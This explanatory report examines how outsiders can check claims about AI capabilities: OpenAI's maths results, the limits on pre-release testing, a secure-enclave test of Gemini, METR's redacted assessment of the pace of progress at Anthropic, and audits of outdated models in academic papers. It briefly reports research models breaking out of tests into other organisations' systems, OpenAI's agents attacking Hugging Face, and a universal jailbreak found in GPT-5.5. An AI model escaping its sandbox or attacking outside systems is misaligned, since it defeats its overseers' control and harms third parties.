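Outsiders can learn more about the success rate when they choose the problems. In February 2026, an earlier internal model attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct, and that experts found a mistake in a sixth that OpenAI had been confident about. Researchers had sometimes asked the model to clarify or refine its reasoning. Ten problems is a small sample, but everyone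 knew the number in advance, so OpenAI could not leave out the failures.

### The Erdős problems of 2025

A correct proof may also have been published before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misinterpretation. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

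OpenAI staff deleted most of their posts, which had presented GPT-5's skill at finding existing solutions as skill at proving new results. The searches were still useful, because it can be hard to find a solution in an old paper that uses different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao considered literature searches the most immediate use of AI in his field.

Lean would not have caught this mistake, since an old proof passes the check as easily as a new one. The novelty of AI results came into question again in August 2026, after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least ten years. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The results went beyond those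 papers, unlike GPT-5's Erdős solutions, but Astra had contributed less than the announcement implied. Willison (2026) also noticed that OpenAI said each solution had cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

### The conditions of outside testing

For most capabilities, outsiders have no equivalent of a proof that they can check themselves. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He mentions the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced it.

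Even testers with early access may not see the final product. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works for all kinds of harmful requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its outside testers had confirmed the repair. Transformer reports that AISI could not verify the final version. The public therefore had independent evidence that the model was dangerous without safeguards, but had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the final safeguards worked.

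Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks before a release. They often share one connection to the model, with capped usage. These limits can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. With a cap of 200,000 tokens a minute, ten attempts would take three and a half days. A team with a week could run two such sets of attempts, with no time left to try a better set-up.

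Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. This gives testers a reason to avoid harsh conclusions, although Chan did not claim that anyone had softened a report. Companies can also limit what testers investigate. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agreed terms did not cover how the behaviour had arisen during training. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training, because a model may show warning signs halfway through that have disappeared by the final version.

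### A double-blind test of Gemini

Testers and AI companies both have secrets to protect. If testers send their questions through a company's normal interface, the company can read them and might train its next model on them. If the company instead gives testers the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), someone might steal them. In August 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, published a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither side saw the other's secrets.

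The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. First, both sides approved the software that would run there. Google could hide parts of its code as long as they used only approved functions, none of which could send data out. The hardware then produced a signed statement of what software was running. The encrypted questions and the model entered the enclave only after this check. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

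The process was supposed to make trust in Google unnecessary, but as MINT Research explains, AVERI still had to trust Google on several points. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the operating system that ran in the enclave, and Google's own services signed and checked the statement about the software.

The test also revealed nothing about the capability of frontier models. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a 2025 family and small enough to run on a single chip, the questions concerned harmful content, and AVERI gave its results only to Google. The method suits fixed lists of questions best, because both sides have to approve the software in advance. A tester looking for a model's limits needs to change the tools and prompts after each failure, which would be slow if every change required new approval.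 The computing added less than 5% to the cost, while most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. The audits will check whether a company complies with its safety obligations, so a company could pass without any outsider measuring what its unreleased models can do.

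## METR inside Anthropic: what unreleased models show about the pace of progress

Audits of the kind Illinois will require may never measure an unreleased model, but Anthropic has already let outsiders examine data on some of its unreleased models. Between August and October 2026, METR investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and concluded that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The result rests partly on three models the public has never used. Before METR published the result, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

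### What Anthropic showed METR

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and published it on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, counts of the code staff had written, internal surveys, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR at length, the team also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration, also collected data for the team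 and met with it frequently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR acknowledged its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow".

Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. Midway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion about that split, so the assessment does not give one.

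METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that companies might refuse it access in future if it criticised the redactions, a pressure other outside testers face too.

The assessment uses code names for the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also lists a much older model, "Unreleased 2022".

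### From index scores to a pace

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9. In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

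LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and, in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. That would make the earlier rate about 15.

The 95% confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was exactly 15 points a year, the recent one could be from about 22 to 42. This interval reflects uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would hardly be noticeable, to 2.9.

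METR judges overall, based partly on evidence the public can't see, that progress is about twice as fast as before. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of those who worked on the project thought a doubling of the pace likely, though not everyone on the team agreed.

The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. This limitation matters because METR's own tests and OpenAI's records both show models doing worse on work that is hard to grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

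### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had already published a lower figure for the acceleration, 1.7, in the system card for its model Claude Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher because it includes data from new, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year, and that someone measures the new pace from October 2025 to the newest model available:

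| Newest model included | Months since October 2025 | Points gained | Points per year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 10 | 21 | 25 | 1.7 |
| Unreleased model | 12 | 29 | 29 | 1.9 |

The estimate goes up because the unreleased model is better than the released models would have led one to expect. At the released models' pace, it would have gained only 25 points in twelve months. If it had done exactly that, the estimate would have stayed at 1.7, however new the model was. (METR's method uses all the models instead of only the newest, so a single model has less influence than in this example.)

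The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. The two figures are therefore not evidence that progress sped up again between the two publications.

The unreleased models are more useful for judging whether progress sped up or only jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher than the models before it. Suppose that its arrival added 14 points at once and that Anthropic's models otherwise kept gaining 15 points a year. The total gain that year would be 29 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. The following year, the gain would fall back to 15 points if there had been a single jump, but would stay at 29 if the faster pace had continued.

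Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump, but that the internal models rule it out because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 fit several other lines to METR's chart, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the data quite well. If the faster growth did not begin until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the figure was 1.69. dprkay suspects that growth was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times only recently. These are quick fits to a chart with few points, and dprkay says the whole pattern might be noise. But they suggest that even allowing for a jump, growth sped up substantially, to about 1.6 times the old rate.

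### Why all developers together give 1.4

METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got an acceleration of 1.4. A smaller ratio doesn't have to mean a slower pace today. For example, if all developers together went from gaining 20 points a year to 28, their acceleration would be 1.4. If Anthropic went from 15 to 29, its acceleration would be 1.9, although the current rates are almost the same.

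According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the old trend was steeper than it looks and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores a better guide to real progress and 1.4 too low. The first explanation is a problem for METR's main estimate and the second supports it, but the published figures can't show which is right.

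A third possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. METR had this degree of access only at Anthropic, so the combined figure presumably leaves out other companies' newest unreleased models. If adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the company's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, adding OpenAI's and Google's might raise the combined figure too.

Combining companies' revenue can also make growth appear to accelerate when no single company's growth has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year all along and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Outsiders may read too much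 into revenue because it is one of the few indicators they can follow without a company's help.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate is much weaker than the estimate of the pace, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

The 80% can be read as AI's share of the extra speed. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra is 0.9. AI would account for about 0.7 and everything else for about 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true figure is 1.3 times the old pace, AI adds only about 0.24, even if the 80% is right.

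A chart of scores shows the pace, but the 80% figure requires a guess about what would have happened without AI. Suppose Ana, the learner driver, improves twice as fast this year as last. She has a new practice app, but she also has a better instructor and more free evenings. Her test marks can show the improvement, but not how much each of the three contributed to it.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. That power was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth would only sustain the earlier pace of progress.

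METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. dprkay points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers can't tell what it was.

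The evidence for AI's share comes largely from interviews and surveys, including the polls in which staff reported working about 12 times as fast. METR thinks this evidence is consistent with a doubling of the pace but hard to interpret. A more direct test would have some teams work without AI for a while, but METR's second developer trial had problems because many programmers refused to work without it.

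Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The 80% estimate therefore doesn't mean AI does 80% of the research.

Thomas Kwa of METR had tried in July to estimate the effect of AI from public information alone. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. A common economic model makes the reasoning easier to follow:

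research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

Here a is the importance of code, between 0 and 1. If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If a is 0.2, the same increase in code raises output by only about 50%.

The weak point is the assumption that code is no wordier than it used to be and that each line is worth as much. METR's first developer trial gives reason to doubt this. Kwa states the assumption openly and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the result is right, it doesn't measure the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power.

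### What Anthropic had said in public

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which assesses the dangers from its models, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

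The public wording was therefore a fair summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

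The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters because crossing a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is supposed to have consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thought in November that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

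Anthropic's later figures for the public came closer to METR's:

| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | less than 2 |
| August risk report, private version | just below 2, plausibly above |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |

These statements don't contradict each other. The "at least 1.5" that Zvi Mowshowitz takes from the Opus 5.5 system card is a lower limit, so it would still be true if the real value were 3. The August report was also about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's 1.9 is about how fast index scores rise, whatever the cause. Still, someone who read only "less than 2" in August and "at least 1.5" in September could easily have pictured a slower pace than the one Anthropic's staff were discussing.

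METR had also contributed to the Opus 5.5 system card. For that work, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model through Anthropic's interface and gave it five tasks. In one, the model competed in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, it judged conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR did not assess whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. At the time, METR's larger assessment inside the company had five weeks left.

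In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Much of the February argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research considerably long before it could do the research alone, a possibility METR investigated in August. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the February report depended substantially on evidence the public could not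 see, including Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In February the conclusion was sound but the published evidence didn't support it, while in August the published wording made the acceleration look smaller than the private report did. Outside readers could have noticed part of the February problem, because they could see that the survey was small, but only someone with access to the private report could have noticed the August one.

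### The dispute over the redactions

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether important findings depended on what was removed. The public version includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

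The bottlenecks help determine whether the doubled pace will last. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Without access to the evidence METR saw, outsiders can't tell what changed its mind or whether it should have changed again.

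METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. As a result, METR writes, the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Redacting such evidence is more troubling than redacting evidence that points clearly one way, for which one trustworthy reader is enough. Other experts might have interpreted the ambiguous evidence differently, and the public loses the chance to hear from them.

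Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that METR was free to reach them independently.

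McCandlish's argument is strong for the details of training methods but weaker for forecasts or a summary measure of progress, since knowing that a rival expects to improve quickly doesn't tell a company how to do the same. It also doesn't explain why other independent reviewers shouldn't see the evidence in confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read material withheld from the public.

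Other critics objected to the acceleration itself. The Indian Express reports that some AI safety researchers and commentators called Anthropic's position contradictory, because the company warns about the dangers of fast progress while helping to speed it up. In September, while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. This criticism has no bearing on whether METR's estimate is right. Anthropic's financial interests are more relevant, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. That makes METR's independent analysis more valuable, though METR still had to rely on the data Anthropic chose to provide.

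Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could have removed any passage or blocked the whole review, and its feedback did not change any of the conclusions. However, the review was fairly light and used only the internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets worth protecting. The right to block publication also makes the absence of redactions less reassuring, because readers may never hear of a review that a company has blocked.

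McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy. That analysis could settle whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold, but it can't supply the missing evidence unless the company releases some of what it removed from METR's version.

### How much insiders know that outsiders don't

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to estimate the advantage of working inside an AI company. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders imagine an outsider who can see in advance everything he would otherwise learn later. They ask how far ahead he would have to see for this to be as useful for AI safety as a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Buck guesses two and a half months, close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

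This figure applies to a researcher who talks to people at these companies all the time and hears many of the rumours. Ordinary news readers are further behind. Employees learn mostly about their own company, and they don't learn everything about it.

Buck and Anders think the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave safely and how their leaders react to bad news. They rank early knowledge of what the models can do second and secrets about algorithms last. They cite OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the company kept secret for about ten months. But competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Even for Mythos Preview, Anthropic published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

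Models 2 to 4 fit this picture only partly. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 more than three months before METR's assessment appeared and had still not released it. But dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and guesses that both models in each pair come from the same initial training. The scores within a pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the current pace. If the guess is right, the public already has models closely related to some of these, and Model 4 is the main unknown.

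The same delay also hides more when progress is faster. In two and a half months, a model's score on Anthropic's index would rise by about 3 points at a rate of 15 points a year, and by about 6 at 29 points a year. Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink at first but to grow a great deal if AI speeds up a company's research so much that it pulls ahead of its rivals. Such a company would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own work. METR's finding makes that possibility more pressing, although Anthropic was still releasing strong models in September.

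Outside assessments are also delayed. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR published its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 on 19 May, seven weeks after that period ended. The assessment of Anthropic appeared only one week after the work ended. But Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models for METR's update of 20 November, so the update's doubling time doesn't reflect Models 2 to 4.

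Access doesn't remove uncertainty either. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If METR is right, both guessed too low despite being well connected. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR's estimate of the speedup still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Buck and Anders also recall that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most employees of American AI companies had expected.

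Forecasters have to rely on this uncertain evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a doubled pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI develops its own successors. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the trend will continue, and the redacted evidence on bottlenecks might support or undermine that assumption.

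Naam thinks forecasts of this kind greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. His critique uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's on how its agents perform at real tasks. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has a public, independent estimate of its pace of progress. Its benchmark scores have been improving twice as fast as before, but nobody outside the company can check whether its agents are also improving twice as fast at the work its researchers give them.

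### What companies have to disclose about unreleased models

Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. California's law SB 53 has a narrower requirement. According to Buck and Anders, companies must report to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The law therefore covers models that have not been released to the public.

These reports go to a state office, so the government may learn from them while the public learns nothing. They also concern risk, and a company can describe a model's risks without disclosing its benchmark scores or how fast the company's models are improving. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on the wording. An official who has no private version to compare it with might accept a sentence such as "not yet by a factor of 2".

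A company could also start using a new model the day after one report and not have to mention it until the next, three months later. At the current pace, Anthropic's models gain about 7 points on the company's index in that time, nearly half of what they used to gain in a year.

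## The research literature: studies that test old models

Anyone can test the models that AI companies have released, and academic researchers publish thousands of papers a year on how well these models diagnose patients, mark essays or write programs. Doctors, teachers and officials may form their view of AI from these papers or from news reports about them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the typical paper tests a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time, and that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

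### How the audit measured the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor, both of Harvard University, searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". They found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. It could also read the full text of 4,766 of these.

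The researchers then looked up each paper's model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a paper tested several models, they used the one with the highest score. They calculated:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the paper's model

Across the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap was 10.45 points. About one paper in six had no gap because it tested the best model available. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, and 12.6 points separate GPT-3.5 Turbo from GPT-4. On a benchmark where the paper's model scores 50%, a model 10.45 points higher should score about 70% if the benchmark has the slope of WeirdML, and about 90% if it has the steeper slope of ARC-AGI.

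The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best public model gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so researchers did move to better models, but only about two thirds as fast as the best model improved. (An earlier version of the analysis gave 10.85 points for the gap and 5.53 for its yearly growth.)

### Why the size of the gap is uncertain

The calculation needs the date researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the full texts give one. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. About 94% of the papers used for the headline figure depend on this assumption. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap is only 3.52 points.

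The assumption matters because the best public model keeps improving. The later the test supposedly took place, the further behind the tested model looks:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

The 180 days are meant to match the typical time between submitting a paper and publishing it. But researchers run their tests before they submit, and the analysis and writing can take months, so for journal articles the delay from testing to publication is probably longer than 180 days and the true gap smaller. Researchers post preprints without waiting for peer review, so the delay for those may be shorter and the gap larger.

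The 746 papers with stated dates are not a fair sample either. Medical papers give a date far more often than programming papers (28% versus 5%). Papers with an accessible full text also come more often from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller. And authors who record their test dates may choose their models more carefully. The median gap at the time of testing was therefore probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points, but the data can't narrow it further. The evidence that the gap grew is stronger, because the estimated growth is positive under every assumption, although it can be as low as 1.83 points a year.

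Someone who reads a paper on the day it appears needs to know how far its model is behind the best one that day, regardless of when the test took place. That gap is close to the 14.84 points in the first row of the table. The audit is therefore better evidence that published results are out of date than that researchers chose models that were already old.

Some model names are guesses too. When a paper mentioned only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They assigned 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 to GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 207 of these name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others refer to "ChatGPT", which by then ran newer models. Guessing the version from the paper's date instead lowers the median gap only to 9.01 points, so the problem mostly affects the largest gaps.

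The two human coders who checked the work also agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. The registered plan required the researchers to stop and fix the problem, but they continued and later applied the highest-score rule instead. That rule tends to produce smaller gaps. If they had used the model furthest behind in each paper, the median gap would have been 14.01 points.

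### Slow publication or old choices

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical records from January 2023 to June 2026. To get around missing test dates, it measured the time from a model's release to the publication of the paper that named it. For the newest model named in each paper, the average rose from about four months to about 18. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

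Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial appeared 21 months after its model's release, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other papers.

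This evidence doesn't rule out slow research as the cause. A trial that began with an up-to-date model may have taken so long that the model was discontinued before the results appeared. The main analysis also seems to treat each paper as if it tested the latest release in the model family it names, so a trial that used the first version of GPT-4 and took two years to appear would look nearly as current as a preprint written in a month. The comparison included only 22 trials.

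Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". A better system may come out the week after a paper is published.

### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap between what a paper tests and the best available AI into three parts. The first is the age of the model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but it was still the most common main model in papers published in the summer of 2025.

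The second is the choice of a cheaper or weaker version. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and the more capable Claude 3 Opus on the same day, so a paper that tested only Sonnet was behind from the start. Among 4,014 papers for which a stronger model of the same family and about the same age was available, the median difference was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of these papers involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart, the maximum gap that counts as about the same age. If OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is used, one day earlier, the pair no longer counts and the median falls to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis' general index, the median difference is zero.

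The third part is unreported settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, can reason at length before it answers or reply straight away, so readers can't tell which mode was tested if a paper gives only the model's name. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% report whether it was on. Only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had any.

The gap in ECI points leaves out this third part. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings, so a paper that tested the best public model with reasoning switched off would have a gap of zero, even though its results could make AI look much weaker than it is.

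### Why the losses can't simply be multiplied

To illustrate how small handicaps add up, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the share of capability that remains after each of nine downgrades, such as no reasoning, no tools or a simpler prompt:

0.95⁹ = 0.63

0.90⁹ = 0.39

Nine settings that each keep 95% of a model's capability would together leave 63%, and nine that each keep 90% would leave 39%.

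The multiplication is correct only if the effect of each setting doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a model solves 100 tasks with both a calculator and reasoning, and 90 with only one of them. Multiplying predicts that it will solve 81 with neither. If it fails the same ten tasks each time, it will still solve 90. But if it had been using each to make up for the loss of the other, it might solve only 60.

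The researchers also apply the method to SWE-bench Verified, where nine steps take the score from 80.8% down to 9.9%, or about 12% of the original. They present this as an illustration, and it would be wrong to read it as a measurement. The first four steps show why:

| What the step is supposed to change | Score | What also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched off | 80.8% to 72.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
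| Cheaper model | 72.5% to 63.7% | Claude Opus 4 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Simpler harness | 63.7% to 33.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 33.6% to 23.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

In the last of these steps, both models ran in the same harness, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing tools. The other five steps are estimates from different comparisons, some of them on mathematics or reasoning tests, and two of the five also involve a change of model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are much better evidence of how much a set-up can lower a score, because both come from the same model.

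### From three chatbots to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general. Their software labelled about 42% that way, but it missed about a quarter of the general conclusions that people found in a sample of 231 papers, so the researchers corrected the figure upwards. The estimate would be 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The odds that an abstract makes a general claim rose by about 23% a year.

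The audit counts a study of ten leading models from several companies the same way as a study of one cheap model, even though the first can support a general conclusion much better. So its result doesn't mean that half of all abstracts are wrong.

A health study led by Oxford researchers illustrates how a general claim spreads. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and recruited 1,298 people in the UK to judge them. Some used a chatbot chosen at random from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while others used any source they liked. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, participants who used a chatbot identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right course of action about 44%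 of the time.

The paper names the three models it tested, but in their summary for the public the researchers write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". The University of Oxford issued a press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), and news stories followed, such as Citizen Digital's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*. Citizen Digital and Science News both name the models in their articles, but anyone who read only the headlines would have thought the result applied to current chatbots in general.

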